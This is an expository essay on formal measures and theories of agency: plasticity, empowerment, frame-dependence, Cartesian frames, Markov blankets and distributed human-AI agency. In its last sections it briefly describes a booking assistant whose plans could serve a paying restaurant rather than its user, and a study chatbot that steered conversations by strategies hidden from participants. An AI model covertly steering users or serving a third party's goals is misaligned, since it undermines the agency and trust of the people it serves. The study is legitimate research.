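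An agent has positive plasticity exactly when, at some step, its observations reduce the uncertainty about its next action. The sealed clock has none, because its movements depend only on its own past. Plasticity doesn't require learning, so a street lamp that turns on whenever a cloud darkens the sky has positive plasticity. The name is therefore slightly misleading, since neuroscientists use "plasticity" for lasting changes in the brain's circuits. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) adopts the same measure but warns that a high value may only show that the agent reacts to its observations, so it proposes also reporting how much the agent's parameters changed. Abel and colleagues suggest that one could instead measure the influence of observations on the agent's policy or its internal state.

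The main result is that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. (Empowerment here means the influence a particular agent actually has, not the maximum possible.) The proof only relabels the terms. The agent's observations are the environment's outputs, so the directed information from the agent's observations to its actions is inward influence for the agent and outward influence for the environment.

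The relabelling is easiest to accept when the environment is another agent. Abel and colleagues imagine Alice and Bob playing poker, where each player's bets are the other's observations. A player with more chips can make more different bets, so winning chips from Bob increases Alice's empowerment. It also means Bob can be more plastic, because he has more to react to.

The result follows from the definitions, so it adds nothing to what we know about how agents work. But it does show that an agent doesn't fully control either quantity. Any agent, however clever, has zero empowerment in an environment its actions can't affect, and zero plasticity in one that gives it no new information.

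### An illustration with one bit

A made-up example shows how the two quantities trade off. An agent tosses a fair coin and sends the result, 0 or 1, as its first action, *A*₁. The environment returns this bit as the observation *O*₁, flipping it with probability *p*. The agent then copies *O*₁ as its second action, *A*₂. The outward influence is I(*A*₁; *O*₁) and the inward influence is I(*O*₁; *A*₂ | *A*₁).

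| Chance of a flip, *p* | Outward influence | Inward influence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.1 | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.25 | 0.19 bits | 0.81 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.5 | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

When *p* is 0, the agent gets back exactly what it sent. It still copies its observation, but anyone who knew its first action could predict its second without the observation. When *p* is 0.5, the observation has nothing to do with what the agent sent, so everything it copies is new information.

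The sum stays the same because of the *chain rule*, which says that the information two variables give about a third is the information from one of them plus whatever the other adds:

I(*O*₁; *A*₁, *A*₂) = I(*O*₁; *A*₁) + I(*O*₁; *A*₂ | *A*₁).

The right-hand side is the sum of the outward and inward influence. The left-hand side is 1 bit, because *O*₁ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever *p* is, and *A*₂ reveals it completely. If *h* is the uncertainty about whether a flip occurred, the outward influence is 1 − *h* and the inward influence is *h*.

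The sum is constant only because the agent copies perfectly. If it ignored the observation and tossed its coin again, the inward influence would be zero and the sum would fall to 1 − *h*. In general there is only an upper limit. Over the same windows, the two influences add up to a mutual information, which can't exceed the entropy of either the observations or the actions. Therefore

empowerment + plasticity ≤ min(*N*ₒ log₂ |*O*|, *N*ₐ log₂ |*A*|),

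where *N*ₒ and *N*ₐ are the numbers of observations and actions in the windows, and |*O*| and |*A*| are the numbers of possible values for each. The formula printed in the paper counts one symbol too few in each window, which would make the limit zero for a single observation, but the argument supports the version above. In the example, the limit is the 1 bit that a single two-valued observation can carry.

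Abel and colleagues conclude that an agent can't maximise its empowerment and its plasticity at once, and that its designers face a dilemma. This is true at the limit, but below it an agent can often gain one without losing the other. With *p* at 0.25, the agent that tosses its coin again has an outward influence of 0.19 bits and no inward influence. If it starts copying its observation instead, it gains 0.81 bits of plasticity and keeps the same outward influence.

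The example also bears on where agency is located. The agent follows the same copying rule in every row of the table, but its plasticity ranges from 0 to 1 bit. As with solubility, interactionists can attribute the plasticity to the agent and environment together, while their opponents can treat its highest value, 1 bit, as a property of the rule alone.

### Rooms, lights and time

The paper illustrates the trade-off with a mouse in a corridor of *n* + 1 rooms, each with a light and a lever. The mouse sees only the light in its own room, and at each step it can pull the lever or move next door. In room *i*, the lever controls the light with probability *i*/*n*, and otherwise a coin toss decides. The lever therefore does nothing in the leftmost room and gives the mouse full control of the light in the rightmost room.

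The middle room of five is like the third row of the table. To simplify, suppose that at each pull the mouse chooses whether the light should be on or off, with equal probability. The lever works half the time. When it fails, the coin gives the wrong result half the time, so the light differs from the mouse's choice with probability 0.25.

Abel and colleagues say that the room on the far left maximises plasticity. More precisely, it offers the mouse the most new information, but a mouse that slept through it would have no plasticity there. If the coin's bias slowly changes, a mouse that stays on the far right always gets the light it wants but never finds out about the coin. Its control therefore leaves it without knowledge it would need if the lever ever stopped working.

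The mouse can partly avoid this tradeoff by moving. The limit applies only when both influences are measured over the same windows, so an agent can have high plasticity in one period and high empowerment in another. Suppose the environment in the one-bit example never flips the first bit but flips the second with probability 0.5, and the agent copies each observation in its next action. The first exchange gives 1 bit of outward influence and the second gives 1 bit of inward influence. The total of 2 bits is twice the limit for either exchange alone, but it equals the limit for a window that covers both. Alternating between the two kinds of influence therefore gives the agent some of each over the whole period, but not the maximum of both.

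### Environments without chance

An agent's plasticity is zero in every deterministic environment. If each observation follows with certainty from the actions so far, someone who knows the actions can work out the observations, so seeing them adds no information.

A mouse is in a maze where the cheese is always at the end of the right-hand passage. It tries the left passage, finds nothing, and goes right from then on. Its plasticity is zero, even though it has learned from what it saw.

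Abel and colleagues answer that such an environment could not have turned out otherwise, so the agent has no alternatives to react to. They relate plasticity to interventions, and suggest measuring it over a set of environments that an experimenter could create by changing the original one. But the mouse's plasticity is still zero if all the environments in the set are deterministic. For example, if the set adds a second maze with the cheese on the left, the mouse's plasticity is zero in each maze, so the higher of the two values is also zero.

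The remedy is to choose the mouse's maze by coin flip and treat the coin and the mazes as one environment. Finding no cheese on the left then gives the mouse 1 bit of information, and its next choice depends on that information, so its plasticity is 1 bit. Whether the mouse counts as plastic therefore depends on whether the experimenter describes the maze as fixed or as drawn at random, even if the mouse takes exactly the same path in both cases.

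Abel and colleagues also suggest measuring the influence on an agent's beliefs or memories. An agent that can remember only its last five observations may find a deterministic environment unpredictable at the seventh step, because it has forgotten how the sequence began. This version would fit learning better, but it loses the original definition's main attraction, which is that it doesn't require looking inside the agent.

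The same argument applies in the other direction. If an agent's policy is deterministic, anyone who knows its past observations can work out its actions, so the actions add nothing to predictions of what it will observe next. Its actual influence, as opposed to the influence it could have, is therefore zero by this measure. For example, a thermostat with a fixed rule would have zero measured influence even if it kept a house warm all winter.

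### Maximising plasticity

Researchers have studied many ways to make agents seek empowerment, but Lucas and Precup (*A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, September 2026) found no existing way to make them seek plasticity as Abel and colleagues define it. A *Bellman equation* expresses the value of a situation as the immediate payoff from the best available choice plus the discounted value of the situation that follows. In Lucas and Precup's equation, the payoff at each step is the mutual information between the new state of the environment and the agent's next action, given the previous state and action. They prove that repeatedly applying the equation leads to a single solution, and that an agent can follow an optimal policy without ever acting at random.

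Their smallest test has two states and two actions. In one state the agent's action determines what happens next, and in the other the agent has no control. The policy that maximises plasticity takes a different action in each state, so its actions reveal which state it is in. Lucas and Precup report that this policy ends with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and, as one would expect from a deterministic policy, no empowerment. The policy that maximises actual outward influence chooses its actions at random, with equal probabilities where it has no control and probabilities of one third and two thirds where it does.

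In a larger test, the agent can cross a bridge into either of two rooms. It can move freely in one, while in the other every action takes it to a random square. The agent heads for the random room, which shows that random outcomes count as much towards plasticity as useful information does, provided that the agent's behaviour varies with them. This isn't a failure of the method, because the experiments deliberately left out rewards.

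Solving the equation also does not quite maximise plasticity as Abel and colleagues define it. Its payoffs are conditioned only on the previous state and action, while directed information is conditioned on all earlier actions. Lucas and Precup report policies that score equally under their equation but differ in total plasticity. They aim to combine plasticity with empowerment and reward in agents that keep learning, which seems more sensible than maximising plasticity alone.

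### Are two positive numbers enough for agency?

Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. The proposal is appealing because it excludes the sealed clock, which nothing influences, and a spectator whose actions change nothing he sees. It also needs no account of beliefs, bodies or consciousness.

But this standard is too permissive. Suppose a telephone repeater passes on each bit it receives, with an error one time in ten, and its output returns to it along a line that flips one bit in four. Its outward influence is about 0.07 bits per step and its inward influence is about 0.41 bits, so it counts as an agent. If an engineer repairs it so that it never makes a mistake, its policy becomes deterministic, its outward influence falls to zero, and it no longer counts as an agent.

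The telephone line also passes the test. An agent's plasticity is its environment's empowerment, and its empowerment is its environment's plasticity, so whenever both numbers are positive for one, they are positive for the other. This makes sense in poker, where Alice and Bob should both count as agents, but it is much harder to accept that a corridor is an agent along with the mouse inside it. The two numbers can't identify the mouse as the agent, so some further condition has to separate agent from environment.

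The criterion also excludes too much if it concerns the influence a system actually has. Both numbers can be positive only if the agent and the environment each behave partly at random. A chess engine that follows a fixed rule therefore fails the criterion however well it plays, and so does anyone who solves a deterministic puzzle.

Potential empowerment avoids this result, but the number may no longer describe the system. If the maximum covers every possible policy, a thermostat that always sends "off" has the same empowerment as one that works, since both could have sent other commands. Abel and colleagues allow a narrower set of policies, to reflect the limits of a robot's body or computing power, but someone then has to decide which policies the system could have followed. If the set contains only the thermostat's fixed rules, one for each setting of its dial, empowerment is zero again,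 because each rule is deterministic.

A sense of agency that includes telephone lines doesn't capture what separates a bacterium from a grain of sand, though it may be useful in mathematics. One could defend the proposal as an account of agency only in this very thin sense, since the paper begins by describing what agents "minimally" are, and Abel and colleagues leave a full analysis for later work.

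### What bits leave out

The most important omission is goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out that neither its formula for empowerment with feedback nor the formula for plasticity contains a variable for a goal. Capdepuy regards this as an advantage. He calls information a "semantic-free" currency that any agent has to deal with, whatever its goals.

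Measuring influence in bits ignores whether the differences an agent can make matter. A passenger who can set a reading light to any of 1,024 colours has 10 bits of empowerment over it, while the captain who decides whether to launch the lifeboats has 1 bit. A pilot who steers at random may also have more outward influence than one who holds a steady course to the airport, because the steady pilot's actions are easier to predict.

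These measures therefore can't replace ratings for competence or responsiveness. But they let interactionists say, as they couldn't before, how strongly a particular agent and environment are coupled and which influences the other more.

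## Where the agent ends and the environment begins

Most people would say without hesitation that the mouse is the agent and its corridor is the environment, and likewise for the thermostat and its room. They must be relying on something besides mutual influence, because neither the loop of actions and observations nor the amount of influence in each direction shows which side is the agent.

### Three conditions for agency

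*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) proposes three conditions that a system must meet to be an agent. One of them, *individuality*, requires the system itself to produce the distinction between itself and its surroundings. A table, a pen, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because they are useful to an observer. A living cell, by contrast, keeps rebuilding the membrane that separates it from the water outside.

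*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is an active source of what happens between it and its environment. Barandiaran and colleagues reject two simpler versions of this condition. The agent can't be defined as whichever side supplies the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and makes only small adjustments. Statistical measures of influence aren't enough either, because someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in almost the same way, except for a split second at the start.

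In that split second, the diver changes the conditions of the interaction, from standing on rock to falling through air. Barandiaran and colleagues call this *modulation*, and express it by adding a third equation to a pair like Beer's:

*S*′ = F(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

*E*′ = G(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

Δ*p* = H(*S*)

Here *S* and *E* are the states of the system and the environment, and *Q* is the conditions under which they interact. The first two equations treat the system and the environment alike. The third treats them differently, because the change in *p*, one part of *Q*, depends on the system's state. An agent needs to modulate the interaction only some of the time. The same leap on a flat lawn would change very little, so even this condition depends partly on the surroundings.

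*Normativity* means that the system acts according to goals or norms of its own, which it can fail to meet. A planet, by contrast, can't fail to obey the law of gravity. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of their tremors, but the tremors aren't actions, because they don't serve any norm of the person's. An interaction can also serve a system's norms without being that system's action. When a cat pulls her kitten close to warm it, the interaction meets the kitten's need for warmth, but the cat is the one acting.

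Barandiaran and colleagues count a bacterium that swims towards food as an agent. They don't discuss the thermostat, but their conditions are easy to apply to it.

| Condition | Swimming bacterium | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | yes, it makes and repairs its own membrane | no, a factory made the casing and an electrician chose what to connect |
| Interactional asymmetry | yes, it changes how it swims | arguable |
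| Normativity | yes, it needs food to keep itself going | no, the owner chose 20 degrees |

The thermostat does not meet the third condition because nothing happens to it if it fails at its task. If the room stays at 5 degrees, the owner is uncomfortable but the thermostat keeps working, whereas a bacterium that never finds food dies.

The second condition is harder to judge. Turning on the boiler changes how the room's temperature develops, which looks like modulation. But one could also treat the boiler as another variable in the first two equations, which removes the third equation. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that this is often the modeler's choice. The same choice arises for the bacterium, since one could treat its rate of tumbling as a variable too.

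They combine the three conditions into a single definition, in which an agent is an autonomous organisation that helps sustain itself by regulating its coupling with the environment. An organisation is autonomous if it is a network of processes, each of which depends on another process in the network, supports another, and would run down by itself. The network need not be alive, and they suggest habits or patterns of brain activity might form one. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) traces agency from self-maintaining protocells up to human autonomy.

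### Agency relative to a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues start from the same definition but divide it into four parts: having a boundary, being the source of one's actions, having a goal, and adapting in pursuit of that goal. They argue that judging any of these requires making a choice first, and they call the four choices together a *reference frame*.

Their example of a boundary comes from the physicist Niels Bohr, who described a person holding a stick. When the person uses the stick to feel their way along a dark passage, it works like an extension of the arm, and they observe the wall at its tip. When they stop to examine the stick, it becomes one of the things they observe. The boundary could reasonably go on either side of the stick, depending on what the person is doing.

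The choice of causal variables affects what counts as the source of an action, as it did with the thermostat's set point. Kenton's group say the same about their method for discovering agents, and MacDermott and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, whose sprinkler is broken. He has no agency in a model that includes only the sprinkler and the grass. But he can still walk around his garden, so a model that includes his movements may show him to be an agent.

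Attributing goals raises the same problem as Dennett's lectern, since one can say that a rock wants to convince everybody that it is a rock. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to work out an agent's reward from its behaviour, has a mathematical version of this problem. If every outcome has a reward of zero, every behaviour is optimal, so behaviour alone can't identify the reward. Researchers must add a principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, and Abel and colleagues count that principle as part of the frame.

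For adaptation, Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so what matters is what it is adaptive to. A driver who always stops at red lights and goes at green ones responds to the light but always follows the same rule. The driver is adaptive if we count changes in actions, but not if we count only changes in the rule. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* proves a more general result of this kind, which they use to argue that any policy can count as adaptive or not.

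If agency requires all four properties and each depends on a frame, then agency depends on a frame too. Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a mathematical definition of a frame for later work.

### What changes when the boundary moves

Moving the boundary can change some of the numbers that researchers use to evaluate learning programs. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers programs that learn to play video games from the picture on the screen. Programmers usually shrink the picture before the learning program receives it. Researchers can treat the shrinking as the environment's last step or as the agent's first. The program does the same thing in both cases, but the best policy may differ.

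A simpler game shows why. A light comes on, red or green with equal chance, and the player scores a point for pressing the button of the same colour. A filter turns the picture grey before the program selects a button, and the program always presses red.

| The filter belongs to | What the agent receives | Best possible average | Program's average | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the agent | a coloured picture | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
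| the environment | a grey picture | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The program misses half the points it could have won if the filter is part of the agent, but plays perfectly if the filter is part of the environment. Competence therefore depends on the boundary when measured by regret, but not when measured by average return. Jiang likewise lists the optimal policy and its value among the quantities that change with the boundary, and the expected return of a fixed policy among those that don't.

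The *Bellman error*, which measures how far an estimate of future reward differs from the reward that follows plus the estimate for the next step, also changes with the boundary. Other researchers had already found that no amount of ordinary data reveals the Bellman error of a single estimate. Jiang considers this obvious, because moving the boundary changes the error but not the data.

Some boundaries are clearly worse than others for a given use. In an extreme case, the environment's state includes every random number the game will use, so the optimal player knows every coin toss in advance. Jiang describes a game where an ordinary learner gains nothing from imitating such an expert. The expert always wins at the last move by using hidden information, so it has no reason to make good moves earlier, and the learner can't copy the last move because it lacks that information.

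Boundary-dependent quantities are still useful because they often make proofs easier. But Jiang proves a guarantee for one standard learning algorithm that holds wherever one draws the boundary, so theorists don't always have to rely on a particular boundary.

### Cartesian frames

Another approach is to treat the boundary as something that one can move, and calculate what happens. Scott Garrabrant developed *Cartesian frames* for this purpose, and Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, present part of the theory to philosophers. A Cartesian frame has a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a rule that gives the possible world resulting from each pair. Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, the slides of an earlier talk, uses this example:

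| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Umbrella** | umbrella in the rain | umbrella in the sun |
| **No umbrella** | no umbrella in the rain | no umbrella in the sun |

The rows are the agent's options and the columns are the environment's. An agent *controls* something if one of its options guarantees it and another rules it out. This agent controls whether it has an umbrella but not whether it rains. The mathematics works equally well if we swap the rows and columns. The weather then becomes the agent and controls whether it rains, and the person with the umbrella becomes its environment.

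An agent can *observe* something if, for any two of its options, it also has the option of following one when that thing is true and the other when it is false. The agent in the table can't observe the weather, because it has no row for taking an umbrella only if it rains. With that row and another for taking an umbrella only if it is sunny, the agent could observe the weather. It could also control whether its umbrella matches the weather.

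Garrabrant proves that an agent can't both control and observe the same thing, as long as the environment has at least one option. Suppose an agent could observe a lamp and also control it with an on switch and an off switch. Since it can observe the lamp, it must also have the option "press off if the lamp is on, and press on if it is off". But neither press can follow this rule, because pressing off leaves the lamp off, in which case the rule requires pressing on, and vice versa. The lamp in this example has only one state, the one that results from the choice, whereas a person who looks at a lamp before switching it off observes its earlier state and controls its later one.

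Under this definition of observing, a bystander with only one option can "observe" everything, because there are no two options to choose between. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* accepts this strange consequence, explaining that the theory is about what an agent can make its choices depend on. This differs from the usual meaning of observation, which is a reason not to rely on the theory alone to decide what a system perceives.

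The theory is more useful for showing what happens when the boundary moves. Suppose Ann and Bob each decide whether to bring an umbrella on a walk. As a couple, they have four options and face two kinds of weather. Ann alone has two options and faces four combinations of weather and Bob's choice. Both descriptions cover the same eight possible worlds, but only the couple controls whether they bring exactly one umbrella. Ann can't ensure this alone, because Bob might make the same choice she does.

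Garrabrant and colleagues call the step from the couple to Ann *externalizing*, because it moves Bob's choice into the environment. The opposite step is *internalizing*. A commitment, such as the couple's promise never to bring two umbrellas, removes one of their options but leaves their environment the same.

Changing the description can matter as much as moving the boundary. Suppose we record only whether the person gets wet:

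| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Umbrella** | dry | dry |
| **No umbrella** | wet | dry |

The person can guarantee staying dry but can't guarantee getting wet, since the sun may shine. So by the definition above, they control nothing in this table, although they control the umbrella in the more detailed one.

### Dependence and arbitrariness

Both results about the umbrella are true, and anyone who uses the same table will get the same result. So a result can depend on a frame without being a matter of opinion. A passenger who walks towards the front of a train may be moving at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the train and 105 relative to the track. Each speed is correct in its own frame, even if nobody measures it.

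Abel and colleagues go further and repeatedly call the choices in a reference frame arbitrary. Their examples show that somebody has to choose and that different choices can lead to different verdicts, but not that no choice is better than another. Someone buying shoes also has to choose a size, and the choice affects the fit, but the right size isn't arbitrary.

They may mean only that a system's inputs and outputs don't determine the choice of frame. They open by asking whether agency is an invariant property of an input-output system, and end by asking which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. On this reading, they are right about goals, as the example of zero reward shows.

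But Barandiaran and colleagues think we have to examine a system's internal organisation as well as its inputs and outputs, and they require the system to produce its own boundary and norms. Abel and colleagues' version requires only a boundary and a goal, which leaves somebody else to supply them. Some of the frame-dependence therefore comes from how Abel and colleagues restate the definition. They could answer that researchers also have to choose how to describe a system's organisation, and the difficulty of telling modulation from ordinary coupling supports that answer.

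Their four examples also don't all show the same thing. Moving the boundary past the stick changes which system we are asking about, but the person is an agent with or without it. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that their case also rests on the other three conditions. Leaving Mr Jones's walks out of a model doesn't stop him from walking, so the model with the broken sprinkler is better described as incomplete than as showing that he lacks agency. Even if we accept Zadeh's point, the answer still depends partly on facts, since a thermostat adapts to temperature and not to light, whichever of the two we ask about.

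We can test how much a verdict depends on the frame by trying several reasonable frames. A bacterium responds to nutrients whether we draw the boundary at its membrane or include a thin layer of the surrounding water. The verdict on an installed thermostat is less stable. On Kenton's definition, the thermostat isn't an agent by itself, but it and the process that designed it together count as one.

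### Markov blankets

Nobody would have to choose a boundary if there were a way to calculate it from data. The best-known proposal of this kind uses *Markov blankets*, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others have applied to living things. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. Once we know the state of the blanket, the inside gives no further information about the outside:

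I(inside; outside | blanket) = 0.

For example, suppose there is food near a bacterium half the time. A receptor on its surface detects whether food is present, but is wrong one time in ten. Something inside the cell copies the receptor's state, and is also wrong one time in ten. The copy correctly indicates whether food is present 82% of the time, so it carries about 0.32 bits of information about the food. But once the receptor's state is known, the copy adds no information about the food. The receptor is therefore a Markov blanket between the food and the inside of the cell. In fuller models, the blanket also includes the parts through which the cell acts on its surroundings.

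MacDermott and colleagues mention separation of this kind as a possible further dimension of agency. Their examples are a cell wall, skin and a company's encryption of its internal emails. One advantage of the idea is that encryption can give a company a boundary in this sense even if its offices are spread around the world.

However, Markov blankets are too common to identify agents. When children pass a whispered message down a line, each child separates those before from those after, because everything the later children hear comes through that child. That doesn't make the first three children an agent. The definition is also symmetrical, so the fact that the receptor separates the cell from the food doesn't show which of the two is the agent.

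Memory causes a further difficulty. Suppose the food stays where it is and the bacterium remembers its previous reading. If the receptor now indicates food, there is a 90% chance that food is present. If the remembered reading agrees, the chance rises to about 99%, and if it disagrees, the chance falls to 50%. The inside of the cell therefore contains information about the food that the receptor's present state lacks, so the receptor is no longer a blanket. Including the receptor's past states could restore the blanket, but the blanket would then no longer be a surface that exists at one moment, as a membrane is.

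These difficulties arise because a Markov blanket is primarily a feature of a statistical model. The philosopher Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues have criticised inferring a real boundary in the world from a blanket in a model. Their criticism seems right, because somebody has to choose the variables before calculating the blanket, and adding or removing a variable can move the blanket. Markov blankets may still help describe a boundary that we have other reasons to accept.

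### Prediction, self-maintenance and purpose

Those other reasons could come from prediction, the system's own organisation, or the purpose of the inquiry. The choice between them is connected to whether agency is an essential characteristic of certain systems or only something that people ascribe to them, a question McGann (2014) raises in *Situated Agency* about Barandiaran and colleagues' definition.

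Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's intentional stance could become a rule for choosing frames, by preferring the frame that best predicts or explains behaviour. Suppose a thermostat's owner sets it to 20 degrees in the evening and turns it down to 16 at bedtime. To predict whether the boiler will come on in the next ten minutes, we can treat the thermostat as an agent whose goal is 20 degrees. For predicting the temperature at midnight next Tuesday, it is better to treat the owner and thermostat together as an agent whose goal is a comfortable house and a low bill.

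The rule therefore works only after someone has decided what to predict. It can also produce ties. We can ascribe the goal of keeping the sensor warm to the thermostat alone, or the goal of keeping the room warm to the thermostat and boiler together. Both descriptions lead to the same predictions while everything is working.

Self-maintenance seems to avoid the need for an observer. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that this is essential, because if an agent needed an observer to distinguish it from its surroundings, that observer, also an agent, would need another observer, and so on forever. This is a good objection to the view that to be an agent is to be treated as one. It doesn't refute frame-dependence, because something can be true relative to a frame even if nobody uses that frame, like the passenger's speed relative to the train.

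Barandiaran and colleagues' rule works well for a bacterium. The processes that make the membrane and the processes inside it depend on each other, so both belong to the agent. A spider's web is a less clear case. The web falls apart unless the spider repairs it, and the spider starves without the web, so the rule seems to make the web part of the agent. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open whether features of the environment that depend on an agent, including tools, should count as part of that agent.

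The rule can also include machines it was probably not meant to cover. A weather station in the Arctic might have a battery that stops working if it freezes, and a thermostat that turns on a heater to keep the battery warm. The battery powers the thermostat and the heater, the thermostat controls the heater, and the heater warms the battery. Each process depends on another to keep running and supports another in turn. Taken literally, the definition makes the station an agent whose thermostat serves the station's own norm. A wind turbine that charges the battery would be outside the agent, even if it were bolted to the station, because it would keep turning if the battery froze. Requiring an agent to rebuild its own parts, as a cell does, would exclude the station, but it would also exclude some of the non-living agents that Barandiaran and colleagues want to allow.

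Self-maintenance is therefore a good guide to whether a system has anything at stake in what it does, but it doesn't help much in comparing chess engines, because no engine's existence depends on the processes that choose its moves.

The purpose of the inquiry has to come first, since it determines whether prediction or self-maintenance is the better guide to where the boundary lies. Otherwise, people may choose the boundary that gives the answer they want. For example, if tenants complain that their flat is cold, the landlord might reply that the thermostat is working perfectly. This may be true if the boundary leaves out a broken boiler. But the tenants asked about their heating, so including the boiler is not arbitrary.

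## Agency in combined systems and in deployed AI

A heating system keeps a flat warm only if its thermostat detects the cold and its boiler supplies the heat. Many agents similarly divide their work between separate systems, and an AI system can now do some of that work while people or other machines do the rest.

### Goals, awareness, plans and means

In one proposal for thinking about future AI systems, an effective agent must have four components in some form. *Goals* are what the agent acts to achieve. *Situational awareness* is its understanding of its circumstances. *Planning capacity* turns a goal and a description of a choice into an action that should serve the goal. *Implementation capacity* is the means of carrying out the action, such as hands, tools, money or employees.

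The four components of an AI agent can each sit in a different system, though it is natural to picture the agent as a single unit because a person has all four in one body. *Scaffolding*, such as the harness around a language model, passes information between the components. People already split agency this way without AI. A client who asks a coach for advice borrows planning capacity. A patient who goes to a doctor for tests and then follows the treatment at home borrows both planning capacity and situational awareness. Someone who hires a web designer supplies the goal and leaves the designer to deal with difficulties. The executor of a will supplies nearly everything except the goal.

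A component is a part of the system that does a job, while a dimension is a respect in which one can rate the whole system. The two are easy to confuse because planning appears on both lists. As a component, planning is whatever produces the plans, and it can be added or removed. As one of Dung's dimensions, it is how far ahead the whole system can make decisions that depend on one another. A better planner may raise that rating, but so may a diary, which produces no plans. Losing one component can also lower several ratings. For example, a delivery robot with a broken camera is less competent and less responsive, though it may start its rounds as readily as before.

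The proposal's most important claim is that a system could make good plans for its users without having goals of its own. This seems possible in principle, since a householder can work out how a burglar would get in without wanting to steal anything. In practice, training a strong general planner might give it goals by accident, or its developers might add some, and those goals could distort its plans. It may also be hard to separate awareness from goals. A cook and a burglar need to notice different things in the same kitchen, so a general-purpose observer may serve each of them less well than observing for themselves. The proposal describes possible designs but doesn't establish how efficient or safe they would be.

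### A company and a dinner reservation

The table divides two combined systems into these components. One is a company that needs a new chief executive, and the other is a woman and the AI assistant she asks to book a restaurant for dinner with her sister.

| Component | Company | Woman and assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | value for shareholders | a pleasant dinner on Friday |
| Situational awareness | employees' reports, a recruitment firm's list of candidates | she knows her sister's allergies, the assistant knows which tables are free |
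| Planning | the board of directors | the assistant |
| Implementation | the company's formal act of appointment | the assistant fills in the form, she pays |

The company has no thoughts or feelings, but in one sense the goal belongs to it, because its directors have a duty to pursue that goal whatever they want for themselves. Whether the company as a whole also has agency depends on how its parts work together. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) adapt Kenton's definition of an agent, requiring a system to generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adjust when that relationship changes. They argue that a group can meet these conditions to a higher degree than its members do, because the members interact with one another and with their surroundings.

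Suppose the company advertises on the radio and listeners stop buying. The sales staff notice, but the board controls advertising and knows only what the staff report. As long as the reports arrive, the company moves its advertising elsewhere. If somebody cuts the reporting line, the company keeps paying for radio advertising, although none of its members has lost any ability. A list of the members' skills would not show this difference. This favours explanatory interactionism, but the agency can still be located in the company, since the reporting line is part of it.

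The dinner example shows how the components help trace a failure. Suppose the assistant books a restaurant where most dishes contain peanuts, and the sister is allergic to them. The plan was reasonable given the information the assistant had, and the fault lay in the scaffolding, which never passed on information about the allergy. A planner that asked about allergies would have prevented the mistake. If the restaurant had paid the assistant's developer for bookings, the fault would be different, because the planning would serve somebody else's goal.

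Swarup (2025), in *Agency in the Age of AI*, argues that tools extend people's agency by widening the range of things they can think and do, so corrupting those tools reduces people's agency. Swarup lists six ways to attack an agent's agency, including blocking its actions, spoiling its plans, shaping its desires and leaving it with only bad options. The paid booking would spoil the woman's plans, while fake reviews would undermine her ability to form true beliefs. She could also lose agency without an attacker, for example by accepting every suggestion uncritically. Swarup concludes that agency is "fundamentally a multi-agent phenomenon", but allows that we can still speak of a single agent's agency, such as the woman's, even though her assistant may increase or reduce it.

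### Who controls a conversation

In a conversation, it is harder to tell what each side contributes, because either can change the subject at any moment. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) studied this in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* with 22 adults who chatted with "Day", a chatbot the researchers had built. On average, participants exchanged 168 messages in about nine sessions over 26 days.

Day was itself a combined system. Before each session, Gemini 2.5 Pro read all the earlier conversations and wrote a profile of the participant, a selection of memories and a set of goals. Claude Sonnet 4 then held the conversation. Day followed one of two strategies, either staying on a subject and asking probing questions or getting "bored" and moving on. Participants knew that Day was a chatbot but not that it had strategies.

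Each participant then had a 40-minute interview in three stages. They reread their conversations and marked anything notable, looked at extracts from other people's, and then saw Day's goals and its profile of them. Two researchers coded the interview transcripts for four dimensions of agency. *Intention* is forming goals or plans, *execution* is acting on them, *adaptation* is adjusting to feedback, and *delimitation* is setting limits on what may happen. The researchers assigned each instance to the human, the AI or both, and could give one remark several codes. If a participant only acknowledged a suggestion from Day, the researchers coded it as the AI's intention. If the participant acted on it, they also coded human execution.

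| Dimension | Human | AI | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | wanting to choose the topic | seeming to want to impress | finding a subject of mutual interest |
| Execution | ending a chat out of boredom | steering the talk elsewhere | meditating mid-chat at Day's suggestion |
| Adaptation | copying Day's exclamation marks | matching the person's energy | asking for criticism and getting more of it |
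| Delimitation | keeping private matters back | declining a role-play | Day adjusting after people objected to its posing as human |

Half of the participants said Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda. Twelve followed its suggestions, including one who went to a bookshop with his girlfriend. Sixteen saw Day adjusting to them, and twelve changed their behaviour in response to Day's. Yun and colleagues conclude that participants and Day construct agency together, turn by turn.

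The final stage of the interview complicates this conclusion. One participant had thought that Day learned not to dig deeper, then discovered that the version with the second strategy never dug deeper. Eleven participants looked back more critically on what had seemed to be learning. But sixteen still credited Day with responding to them, and people kept saying that it "wanted" things. One compared Day to a vacuum cleaner, which people can use without understanding it.

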